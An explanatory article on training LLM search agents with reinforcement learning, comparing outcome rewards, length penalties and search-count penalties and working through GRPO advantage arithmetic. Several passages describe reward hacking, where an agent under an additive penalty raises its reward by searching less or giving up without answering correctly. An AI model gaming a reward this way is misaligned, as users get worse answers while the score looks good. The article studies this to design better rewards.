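# Length and Search-Count Penalties in Training Search Agents, and the Risk of Too Little Searching

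## How search agents are trained, and why they search too much

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine and read the results while it works towards an answer. The knowledge stored in the model's weights, called parametric knowledge, stops where its training data ended and is unreliable on obscure facts, so the agent searches to fill the gaps. Earlier systems mostly fetched documents once and then wrote an answer from them, whereas a search agent can read the results, work out what is still missing and query again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces how the field moved from single-shot retrieval to search agents.

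Developers now commonly train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. If the rule scores only the final answer, the agent tends to search more than it needs to, so many developers subtract reward for long reasoning or for each search. If this penalty is too large, the agent can end up answering from memory when it should have searched.

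A trajectory is one complete attempt at a question, including the agent's reasoning, searches, results and answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's perfume named Curious was born. This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires combining two or more separate facts, in this case who the singer is and where she was born. The agent reasons that it must first identify the singer, searches for information about the perfume, and finds that she is Britney Spears. It reasons again, searches for her birthplace, and reads a passage that gives it as McComb, Mississippi. The agent now has the whole answer, but it runs a third search, for the location of McComb, before it replies.

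That third search is an example of over-search, which means searching for what the model already knows or has already found. Jin and colleagues view it more favorably, as the agent verifying its own conclusion. Such checks can be useful, but here the agent had already found a passage that named the state.

Under-search, the opposite fault, is failing to search when the answer needs outside information. On the perfume question, a model that Jin and colleagues trained without a search engine took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered "Houston". That model could not search, but a search agent that gave the same answer without sending a query would be under-searching. Real agents do this. *Search Wisely* (2025) reports an error rate above 72% in the reasoning steps of one trained agent, R1-Searcher, on questions where it made no search.

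### Rewarding the answer and nothing else

A lot of later work builds on the set-up of Search-R1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026) still took it as "the reference recipe" and the baseline to reproduce.

The model being trained is called the policy, and it chooses each action based on everything in the trajectory so far. In Search-R1, an action is a stretch of text that ends in either a query or an answer. The prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, to put a query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge, and to answer once it needs nothing more. It also allows the model to search "as many times as you want", although the software stops a trajectory after four actions by default. When the model closes a query, the software pauses generation, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and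 adds the three best passages to the text before the model continues.

At the end comes the reward. It is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise, which makes it an outcome reward: it depends only on whether the answer is correct. A good query earns nothing by itself. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

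where $x$ is a question, $y$ a trajectory, $r$ the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and discourages large departures. Jin and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ at 0.001, so the pull is weak. The number of searches appears in neither term.

A trajectory also contains search results, such as Wikipedia passages, that the model did not write. Without a correction, training would raise or lower the probability of these tokens too, so each update would partly teach the model to reproduce search results. Search-R1 masks the retrieved tokens, which excludes them from the update but still lets them influence what the model writes next. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, masking raised the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question-answering datasets from 0.343 to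 0.431.

The same 0.431 compares with 0.304 for a system that retrieves once and then answers, and with 0.276 for a model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine. Access to search therefore greatly increases the reward.

### From rewards to updates

To decide how to change the weights, the training algorithm compares each trajectory's reward, which is 1 or 0, with the expected reward. The difference is called the advantage. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the tokens the model generated in that trajectory more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. Jin and colleagues tried two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

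Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a critic, a second model that learns alongside the policy to predict how much reward a partly written trajectory will earn. PPO also limits the size of each step, so a single lucky trajectory cannot change the policy very much. It compares a token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once the ratio has moved more than a set margin in the favourable direction (20% in Search-R1), moving it further does not improve the training objective.

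Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the limit on step size but does away with the critic, which saves the memory and computation of training a second model. It samples a group of $G$ trajectories for the same question and scores each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. The advantage is positive when the trajectory scores above the group's mean and negative when it scores below, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

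If four trajectories in a group of five, the size that Search-R1 used, answer correctly and one does not, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each correct trajectory then has an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, and the wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the deviation is then small. The one failure in this group weighs twice as much as a failure would in an evenly split group.

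In Search-R1's experiments, GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed in long runs, while PPO stayed stable. Both algorithms optimize the same reward, so the choice between them has only a secondary effect on the number of searches.

### Why searches pile up

Suppose an agent could answer now and be right with probability $p_0$, or search once more and be right with probability $p_1$. An outcome reward has no penalty for searching, so the expected gain from the search is $p_1 - p_0$. A gain of one percentage point is enough to favour the search, however slow or expensive the search engine. If the agent already has the answer, the two probabilities are equal, and the reward does nothing to discourage an unnecessary search.

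GRPO's formula gives the same result. Suppose the one wrong trajectory in the group of five never searched, and the four correct ones searched one, two, two and four times. All four correct trajectories receive an advantage of 0.5, so the update favours the one with four searches as much as the one with a single search, and it strongly discourages the one with none. If all five trajectories are correct, every advantage is zero, and the group does nothing to discourage unnecessary searches. *ARBOR* (2026) describes such groups as far from rare in the training of search agents. One trajectory goes straight to the evidence, another stumbles on the answer after redundant detours, and both earn the same reward.

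Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, observed this when they trained a search agent on an outcome reward alone. The share of trajectories with no search fell quickly and was close to zero by step 50, so the agent was searching by default, whether or not a question called for it. The share of searches made after the agent already had sufficient evidence rose throughout training and ended at about half.

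They also tested outcome-only agents built on three different models, trained with GRPO and capped at five searches. The agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.9 searches per question over seven benchmarks, and they searched on every question that the model could answer correctly without searching. The same tests also counted a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agreed with the documents returned. Only 13% to 16% of searches were redundant by this measure, but it would miss a search for an unfamiliar fact that the agent no longer needed, which the other measure would count.

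In Search-R1, too, searches per question rose during training. But this tendency depends on the search engine. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with search engines of different quality. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped using it. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords, it searched more and more to make up for poor results. With E5, a stronger engine that matches by meaning, it settled on a moderate number of searches. But the outcome-only agents in *SAAS* over-searched even with E5, and a moderate number of searches can still include many that the agent did not need.

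Two other runs went against the trend. *ModalSearcher* (2026) trained an agent that searches both images and text, using a reward of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for correct format, with no penalty for searching. Repeated searches became less frequent over 110 training steps. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), outcome-based training of the search component in a multi-agent system ended searching altogether. The share of attempts with no search rose from 0.5% to 100% between steps 300 and 400. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and to 19.2% by step 500.

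In both of these runs, searching may have reduced the agent's reward. In *ModalSearcher*, some trajectories reached the turn limit, and a trajectory cut off before it answers presumably earns no accuracy reward. These cut-offs became rarer over the same 110 steps. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, only half of the attempts at step 300 produced a final answer, compared with 99.3% once searching had stopped. If long searches keep an agent from finishing, an outcome reward indirectly discourages them. This is a conjecture, because *MultiAgent-OPD* does not isolate the cause of its collapse. Usually, however, the agent can search several times and still answer well within its limits, as in *SAAS*.

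### What over-search costs

Each search holds up the answer until the engine replies, and because a later query often depends on an earlier result, the delays add up. Then there is the bill. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, express it in tokens, using coefficients based on typical commercial prices:

$$\text{cost} = \text{tokens written} + 0.25 \times \text{tokens read} + 500 \times \text{searches}$$

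At these rates, the needless third search in the perfume example counts as much as writing 500 tokens, before adding the passages that the model then had to read. Dividing the total by the number of correct responses gives the tokens used per correct response. Across nine models that they had not trained for the purpose, Xie and colleagues found that access to search roughly doubled this figure, from 382 to 765, and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini use anywhere from 0 to 19 rounds of search, the first round improved accuracy a lot and accuracy peaked at around seven rounds, but the tokens used per correct response kept rising all the way to 19.

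Searching can also make answers worse. Half of the questions in that study had no proper answer, because they asked about the future, rested on a false premise or left out essential information. The models correctly said so 54.7% of the time without search, but only 47.7% of the time with it. They searched, found passages that seemed relevant, and answered. Results from Search-R1 hint at the same effect on ordinary questions. When Jin and colleagues had the engine return five passages per search instead of three, average accuracy dropped from 0.431 to 0.400, and they suspect that irrelevant passages caused the drop. They didn't vary the number of searches, but an extra search also adds passages to the model's context.

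An outcome reward never reflects delay or search fees, and it reflects distraction only when the distraction makes the answer worse. The obvious remedy is a penalty, deducted from the reward, for each search or for the length of the trajectory.

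## How length and search-count penalties are written

Developers first wrote length penalties for reasoning models, which work through hard questions in long chains of text and usually have no search engine. When trained with an outcome reward, these models kept checking after they had found the answer, a fault much like over-search. One model wrote more than a page when asked "How much is 1+1?"

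### Penalising length

That example comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, who wrote one of the earliest length penalties. Their reward is

$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}]\,\bigl(1 - \alpha f(y)\bigr), \qquad f(y) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{L(y) - \operatorname{mean}(L)}{\operatorname{std}(L)}\right)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. The mean and standard deviation are of the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same question $x$. The sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, with $0 \le \alpha < 1$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter gets 0.95,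 and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.85.

The formula compares responses only with others to the same question, so it does not penalize the model when a hard problem needs a long solution. Because $\alpha$ stays below 1, even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

At about the same time, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set the length. The prompt states a target $L_T$, and the reward in the version called L1-Exact is

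$$r = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}] - \alpha\,|L(y) - L_T|$$

so a response loses reward for falling short of the target as well as for overshooting it. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling and rewards only correct answers. Other developers soon took both up. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company NAVER, describes about 300 training steps with L1-Exact, to teach the model to respect a limit, and then about 100 with L1-Max, to shorten its reasoning wherever possible. The limits ran from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

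By 2026 there were enough of these rewards for Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, to propose a general form that covers most of them:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \gamma\, R_{\text{len}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for accuracy, $R_{\text{len}}$ is a term that depends on length, and $\gamma$ determines when and how strongly that term counts. Arora and Zanette's reward fits if $R_{\text{len}}$ is $-\alpha f(y)$ and $\gamma$ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. They wrote a multiplicative penalty, a factor that scales the reward for correctness, and it turns into an additive penalty, one subtracted from that reward, as long as the subtraction applies only to correct answers. The choice between a multiplication sign and a minus sign therefore matters less than it seems. What matters more is how the reward treats wrong answers,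 and here the designs that Zhao and colleagues collect differ a good deal:

- Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a length term that ran from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer could lose reward for being long but could not gain any for being short.
- LASER-DE adds a bonus to correct answers below a length threshold, and also to wrong answers above it, so a model that is failing has a reason to keep thinking.
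- A "mastery-gated" penalty applies only when every sampled attempt at the question is correct. It starts at the median length of those attempts.

Zhao and colleagues prefer a cruder reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and the response is within a fixed length limit, and 0 otherwise. This gives up Arora and Zanette's guarantee, since a correct answer one token over the limit earns the same as a wrong one. Search-R1's cap of four actions has a similar effect when an agent needs more than four.

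Tokens are also not the only measure of length. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, count reasoning steps, which they detect by words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that tend to open a new line of thought. If a response has $k$ steps and the correct responses in its group average $\mu$, the reward for a correct answer is proportional to

$$1 - b \tanh\!\left(\frac{k - \mu}{\mu}\right)$$

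where tanh keeps the adjustment between $-b$ and $b$, and Chen and colleagues set $b$ to 0.5. A correct answer with twice the average number of steps keeps 62% of its reward, and one with half the average gets 123%. Their objection to counting tokens is that the count cannot separate repetition from a check the solution needs, so a model under pressure may cut both.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with Kimi's token penalty scored 60.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against 73.3% with Step-GRPO, a gap of four problems out of 30. Averaged over six benchmarks, the gap was 3.7 points. Step-GRPO also cut some training attempts short once the model was confident of its answer, and it led to longer responses than the token penalty did, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from counting steps instead of tokens.

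### How a length penalty also penalises searching

None of these formulas includes a search engine, but any of them will discourage searching when applied to a search agent, because each search lengthens the trajectory by a query and usually some reasoning.

How much longer depends on whether the count includes the text that the search engine returns. For a reasoning model without tools this question never comes up, since the model writes every token itself. For a search agent it can change the penalty several times over, as the work of Hashemi, Rühle and Rajmohan (2025), in *Cost-Aware Retrieval-Augmentation Reasoning Models with Adaptive Retrieval Depth*, makes clear. They built Dynamic Search-R1, a version of Search-R1 that fetches one document per query and lets the agent ask for more from the same results. They tried two measures of cost. The first, which they call memory-bound, is the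 total number of tokens, retrieved text included. The second, called latency-bound, estimates the time the language model needs:

$$c = 0.4098\, n_{\text{written}} + 0.0568\, n_{\text{retrieved}}$$

Here $c$ is in milliseconds, $n_{\text{written}}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, and $n_{\text{retrieved}}$ is the number it received from the search engine. The coefficients are averages that Hashemi and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one A100 graphics processor. Writing a token takes about seven times as long as reading one, because the model writes tokens one by one but can read the tokens of a passage in parallel.

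Suppose a search leads the agent to write 50 extra tokens and brings in 350 tokens of retrieved text. A penalty on written tokens counts 50, while a penalty on all tokens counts 400, eight times as much. The latency measure adds 20.5 milliseconds for the writing and 19.9 for the reading, so including the retrieved text only nearly doubles the total.

Real trajectories may be even more lopsided. Hashemi and colleagues report that Search-R1 averaged 1,083 tokens and 88.82 milliseconds per question on Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people typed into Google. If both averages follow the rates above, the model wrote fewer than 80 of those tokens and the search engine supplied the rest. A penalty on total length would then mostly penalize retrieval.

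Neither measure includes the search engine's response time or its fees. A developer who pays for each query would have to add a term for those fees.

### Putting the cost into the update

Hashemi and colleagues also had to decide where the cost should enter the training. For GRPO they left the reward alone and subtracted the cost from the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} - \alpha\, \frac{c_i - \operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

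The second fraction compares the cost $c_i$ of trajectory $i$ with the costs of the other trajectories for the same question. So, as in Arora and Zanette's formula, the agent is not penalized just because a question is hard and needs a lot of retrieval. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$.

In the previous section's group of five trajectories, the wrong one made no searches and the four correct ones made one, two, two and four. If the penalty is proportional to the number of searches, the correct trajectories no longer share an advantage of 0.5. The one with one search gets 0.62, those with two get 0.47, and the one with four gets 0.17. The wrong trajectory rises from −2 to −1.73 because this formula rewards it for making no searches.

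The formula of Hashemi and colleagues keeps cost and reward in separate fractions, so $\alpha$ multiplies the cost after the scaling and keeps its effect. If the penalty is inside the reward instead, and every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies these small differences. Arora and Zanette work out a case in which the rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The shortest answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, whatever the value of $\alpha$, so a penalty meant to be mild acts like a severe one. When they trained a model this way, responses shrank quickly and accuracy fell sharply, and they left out the division in their own method.

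For PPO, Hashemi and colleagues did put the cost into the reward that the agent receives at the end of the trajectory:

$$\max\{\varepsilon r,\; r - \alpha c\}$$

where $r$ is 1 or 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A correct answer earns $1 - \alpha c$, but never less than 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0 at any cost, so it gains nothing from being cheap. Since $c$ is in raw units here, $\alpha$ has to match them. At the 88.82 milliseconds that Search-R1 averaged, any $\alpha$ above about 0.009 would already push a correct answer down to the minimum of 0.2, where further searches cost nothing more.

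### Penalising the number of searches

A search-count penalty ignores tokens and counts queries. In the simplest additive version, each search has a fixed price $\lambda$:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}] - \lambda n$$

where $n$ is the number of searches. There is no minimum as in the PPO reward above, so a wrong answer with searches earns less than zero.

Instead of charging for each search, a developer can penalise the decision to search at all. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, did this with an agent that answers questions about pictures and can search by image or by text. Their reward is

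$$r = (1 - w)\cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}] \cdot p + w \cdot \text{format}$$

The format score is 1 if the agent followed the required layout and 0 if it did not, and its weight $w$ is 0.1. The factor $p$ is 1 if the agent made no search, and it has the same lower value whether the agent made one search or two, the most it can make. Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to try its own knowledge first and search only when it had to.

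Wu and colleagues set the "search penalty factor" to 0.1, which could mean two things. If searching multiplies the accuracy score by 0.1, a correct, well-formatted answer that used search gets a reward of 0.19. If searching reduces the accuracy score by 10%, the same answer gets 0.91. The second reading is more plausible, because they report only slightly higher rewards when training without the penalty, even though that agent came to search almost all the time. If the penalty had multiplied the accuracy score by 0.1, removing it should have raised rewards much more.

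OTC-PPO combines features of both, with a factor that keeps falling as the searches add up. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, designed it for agents that use tools in general, and tested it with a search engine and OTC's GRPO version with a code interpreter. They wanted to save money and time, but they also worried about "cognitive offloading", meaning that a model which can always call a tool may fail to develop its own reasoning. This worry applies better to arithmetic than to facts, since no amount of reasoning will produce a birthplace that the model never learned. The reward is

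$$r = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}] \cdot \cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of searches and $c$ is now a constant that sets how quickly the reward declines. With no search the cosine is 1. As $m$ grows, the angle approaches a right angle and the cosine approaches 0 without reaching it, so a correct answer always earns something. Wang and colleagues set $c$ to the maximum number of calls, which was four for search. A smaller constant makes the penalty harsher: with $c = 1$, a single search would already halve the reward.

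Search-R1's prompt allows unlimited searches, whereas the OTC-PPO prompt includes the instruction to "make every search call count". A comparison between the two methods therefore measures the combined effect of the prompt and the search-count penalty.

The table gives the reward for a correct and a wrong answer under the three search-count penalties. The fixed penalty is 0.1 per search, an illustrative value. The factor applied when the agent searches at all is 0.9, which is the more likely reading of MMSearch-R1. The table omits format scores, and its columns for three and four searches extend MMSearch-R1's rule beyond its limit of two searches.

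| Penalty | Answer | 0 searches | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | 4 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per search, $\lambda = 0.1$ | correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| | wrong | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Factor of 0.9 if any search was made | correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OTC-PPO, $c = 4$ | correct | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
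| | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a correct answer, the first search lowers the reward by about the same amount in all three cases, between 0.10 and 0.13. Under the MMSearch-R1 rule, further searches don't lower it any more. Under OTC-PPO, the second search lowers it the most, by 0.16, and the fourth lowers it by only 0.09. For a multi-hop question that needs two searches, OTC-PPO therefore lowers the reward by 0.29 even if the agent makes no unnecessary searches.

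### Why OTC multiplies instead of adding

Wang and colleagues decided against adding the cosine to the reward for correctness, mainly because they were concerned about reward hacking, where a model scores well on the reward as written but fails at what it was meant to encourage. They found that training was unstable with the additive version and that the model could raise its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

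Adding the cosine rewards the agent for searching less even when its answer is wrong. A wrong answer earns 1 with no searches and 0.5 with four, whereas both would earn 0 if the cosine were multiplied. On a question that the agent always gets wrong, the additive reward therefore still trains it to search less, while the multiplicative reward gives it nothing to learn from. Adding the cosine does not make a wrong answer with no searches more attractive relative to a correct answer with four, because the correct answer earns 0.5 more under both versions (1.5 against 1 with addition, 0.5 against 0 with multiplication). The fixed search penalty in the table has the same weakness as the additive cosine.

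Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, taken from Arora and Zanette. If the model can learn any behaviour, and every question has some response that answers it correctly, then the policy with the highest possible expected reward answers every question correctly, because any correct response earns more than any wrong one. The proof is sound under those assumptions, but it does not show that training will find this policy. The same reasoning also applies to the additive penalty. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per search and at most four searches, a correct answer earns at least 0.6 and a wrong one at most 0, so the case for multiplying instead depends on what happens during training.

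Even then, the protection depends on what the factor multiplies. Many developers add a small reward for correct format, and Wang and colleagues allow for this by applying the factor to the sum of the answer and format rewards. Suppose the format reward is 0.2. A wrong but well-formatted answer then earns 0.2 with no searches and 0.1 with four, so the incentive to fail with fewer searches returns in a weaker form. Wang and colleagues accept this because they think a wrong answer might as well use few searches, and they note that correct answers still earn far more. MMSearch-R1 avoids the problem because its factor does not multiply the format score.

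### A bonus for the fewest searches

The penalties in the table assign the same reward to a correct answer with two searches whether the question needed two or none. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher++*, tried to take the question into account by comparing several attempts at it. An attempt earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 2 for a format error. On top of this comes a bonus:

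$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases} \min(2s^2,\, \eta) & \text{if the answer is correct and } t = t_{\min} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the number of searches in the attempt, $t_{\min}$ is the fewest searches in any correct attempt at the same question, and $s^2$ is the variance of the search counts. The constant $\eta$ caps the bonus to keep training stable.

Song and colleagues scale the bonus by the variance in search counts, which they take as a sign of how necessary the searches were. If all attempts at a question use two searches, the variance is zero and there is no bonus, since nothing suggests that the agent could have managed with fewer. If some correct attempts use one search and others use four, the extra searches were probably avoidable, and the bonus is large.

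In the group of five used earlier, the search counts of the four correct trajectories have a variance of about 1.19. Before the cap, the bonus would be 2.4, more than twice the reward for a correct answer. Including the wrong trajectory, which made no search, would raise the bonus to 3.5, so the cap matters in practice. Only the trajectory with one search receives the bonus. The correct trajectories with two and four searches earn 1 each, so the reward does not distinguish a small excess from a large one.

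Training depends on how a trajectory scores relative to others, so a bonus for one attempt acts as a penalty on the rest, although Song and colleagues present it as encouragement to use internal knowledge. Wrong answers never receive the bonus, but a lucky guess can. If one attempt guesses correctly without searching, $t_{\min}$ is zero, and every attempt that looked the fact up gets no bonus.

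## Why a penalty can teach a model not to search

Developers add a penalty to give an agent a reason to skip searches, but the penalty also applies to searches the agent needs. If the penalty for a search is larger than the reward the search adds by improving accuracy, the agent gets more reward on average by answering from memory, and training encourages it to do so.

### The break-even point

Let $p_0$ and $p_s$ be an agent's chances of answering a question correctly from memory and after $k$ searches, respectively. When only correctness counts, searching gains the agent $p_s - p_0$ on average. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, give the same difference for agents that call visual tools, such as a text reader. The next two conditions extend it to penalised rewards using simple algebra and are not published results.

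With an additive penalty of $\lambda$ per search, an agent that searches earns $p_s - \lambda k$ on average, so searching pays only if

$$p_s - p_0 > \lambda k$$

With a multiplicative penalty, a correct answer after $k$ searches earns a fraction $g$ of the full reward, so searching pays only if

$$g\,p_s > p_0$$

Under OTC-PPO's reward, $g$ is about 0.71 after two searches. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after two searches. Its average reward is 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.57 if it searches and 0.60 if it answers from memory. The reward therefore favours answering from memory, even though those answers are wrong twice as often. The two searches would have to raise accuracy to about 85% to match the reward for answering from memory.

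An additive penalty can even make giving up the best choice. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the penalty per search $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the agent finds the answer 30% of the time after four searches and never from memory. Searching then earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 on average, while a wrong guess without a search earns 0.

The table shows how accurate the agent's memory must be before answering from memory earns as much as searching.

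| Searches | Search succeeds 80% of the time: $\lambda = 0.1$ | Search succeeds 80% of the time: OTC-PPO | Search succeeds 30% of the time: $\lambda = 0.1$ | Search succeeds 30% of the time: OTC-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 69% | 20% | 26% |
| 2 | 60% | 57% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 50% | 47% | 0% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | always earns more | 15% |

When searching usually works, the two penalties have almost the same break-even points. The points differ more when searching usually fails, because the additive penalty lowers the reward on every attempt that searches, while the factor lowers it only on correct ones. Under a factor $g$, an agent can earn more reward by not searching even if its accuracy drops, as long as the drop is less than $(1-g)\,p_s$. This limit is a tenth of $p_s$ for MMSearch-R1 if its factor is 0.9, the likelier reading, and half of $p_s$ for OTC-PPO with four searches.

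Multi-hop questions add a difficulty because the searches may help only in combination. In the perfume example, a single search identifies the singer, but the agent must still recall her birthplace from memory. If the agent is right 30% of the time with either no search or one, and 90% of the time with two, its average rewards under OTC-PPO are 0.30 for no search, 0.26 for one and 0.64 for two. Two searches earn the most, but if the agent tends to stop after one, searching lowers its reward.

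### Questions that memory cannot answer

If $p_0$ is zero, the condition $g\,p_s > p_0$ holds whenever searching has any chance of success. A purely multiplicative penalty therefore never makes guessing the better choice on a question the agent cannot answer from memory.

*ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the MMSearch-R1 penalty for creating a "reward-action mismatch". On a question that requires a search, the agent must search to have a chance at the accuracy reward, but the penalty reduces its reward for doing so. The paper calls this a "fundamental logical contradiction" that keeps the agent from learning when to search.

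In Yan and colleagues' version of the reward, with a factor of 0.9 for searching and a weight of 0.1 on format, a correct answer after a search earns 0.91 and a well-formatted wrong guess earns 0.10. There is no contradiction here, because the agent loses 0.09 only relative to a correct answer from memory, which it cannot give. Under GRPO, which they use, even this loss disappears if every correct attempt in a group searched and all attempts have the right format. The rewards are then 0.91 and 0.10 instead of 1 and 0.10, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives exactly the same advantages.

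Yan and colleagues count a question as requiring a tool if the base model fails all eight attempts without one. $p_0$ could still be above zero, because a model with a 10% chance of guessing right would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. On such a question, the penalty can favour guessing only if searching succeeds less than about 11% of the time.

Still, when Yan and colleagues trained an agent with this penalty, it searched less than their own agent, even on hard benchmarks. An objection by Tang and colleagues is a better starting point for explaining how this could happen. They call a uniform penalty too coarse because the usefulness of a search depends on the question and on what the current model knows. The penalty also gives the agent no guidance on when to start or stop searching.

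The agent needs a good sense of its knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it can answer from memory and those it cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that it is right from memory on 95% of one kind of question and 25% of another, that two searches bring it to 80% on both, and that each kind makes up half of its training. If the agent can tell the two kinds apart, it does best under OTC-PPO by searching only on the second, where its average reward is 0.57 with searches and 0.25 without. If it cannot, it has to treat all questions alike. Answering from memory then earns 0.60 on average, more than the 0.57 from searching, so it stops searching, and its accuracy on the second kind is 25% when it could have been 80%. A factor can therefore cause under-search even on questions where searching would earn more reward.

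### When every attempt in a group is wrong

So far the comparison has been between average rewards. The updates that GRPO makes can favour memory more strongly than these averages do.

GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same question. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves as a lemma that adding the same amount to every reward in a group therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the attempts are wrong, they get the same reward for correctness, so only the penalty distinguishes them.

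With an additive penalty of 0.1 per search, five wrong attempts that made zero, one, two, two and four searches would have the following advantages.

| Searches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.36 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1.66 |

The update strongly favours the attempt in which the model gave up at once and discourages the one in which it tried hardest. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.001 would not help, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences between rewards, so the advantages stay almost the same.

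All-wrong groups are most common on the hardest questions. If an agent has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, a group of five attempts will be all wrong 59% of the time. Many of these questions call for more searches or better queries, but the additive penalty trains the agent to search less. This is consistent with the reward hacking that Wang and colleagues saw when they added OTC's tool reward instead of multiplying by it.

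A multiplicative penalty avoids this as long as wrong answers get zero reward, because all five rewards are then zero and the group has no effect. Including a format reward in the product brings the problem back in full. If the format reward is 0.2 and is scaled by OTC-PPO's factor, GRPO gives the wrong attempt with no searches an advantage of 1.45 and the one with four searches an advantage of −1.52. The much larger reward for a correct answer makes no difference here, because the group contains no correct answer.

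Hashemi and colleagues' formula, which scales cost and correctness separately, would limit the advantage of the attempt without a search to 0.27, but training would still favor not searching.

### When every attempt is right

The penalty can discourage searching in the opposite case, where the agent already knows how to get the answer. Suppose four attempts are all correct. Three searched and received a reward of 0.95, while the fourth answered from memory and received 1. The mean is 0.9625 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so each attempt that searched gets an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth gets 1.73. A penalty of 0.0005 instead of 0.05 would give the same advantages.

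Arora and Zanette's example of correct answers with different lengths is another case of this effect. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the effect more generally. When every response in a group has the same main reward, the weight of any added term cancels almost completely, as long as the term varies by much more than the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator. The main reward in that paper is for agreeing with the majority answer, so every response in a unanimous group can be wrong.

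The weight does not cancel in this way when a group has both correct and failed attempts. If one of the three attempts that searched had failed, the other two would get 0.54 each and the attempt from memory would get 0.66, a small difference. A fixed penalty therefore has more effect as an agent improves, because more of its groups are entirely correct.

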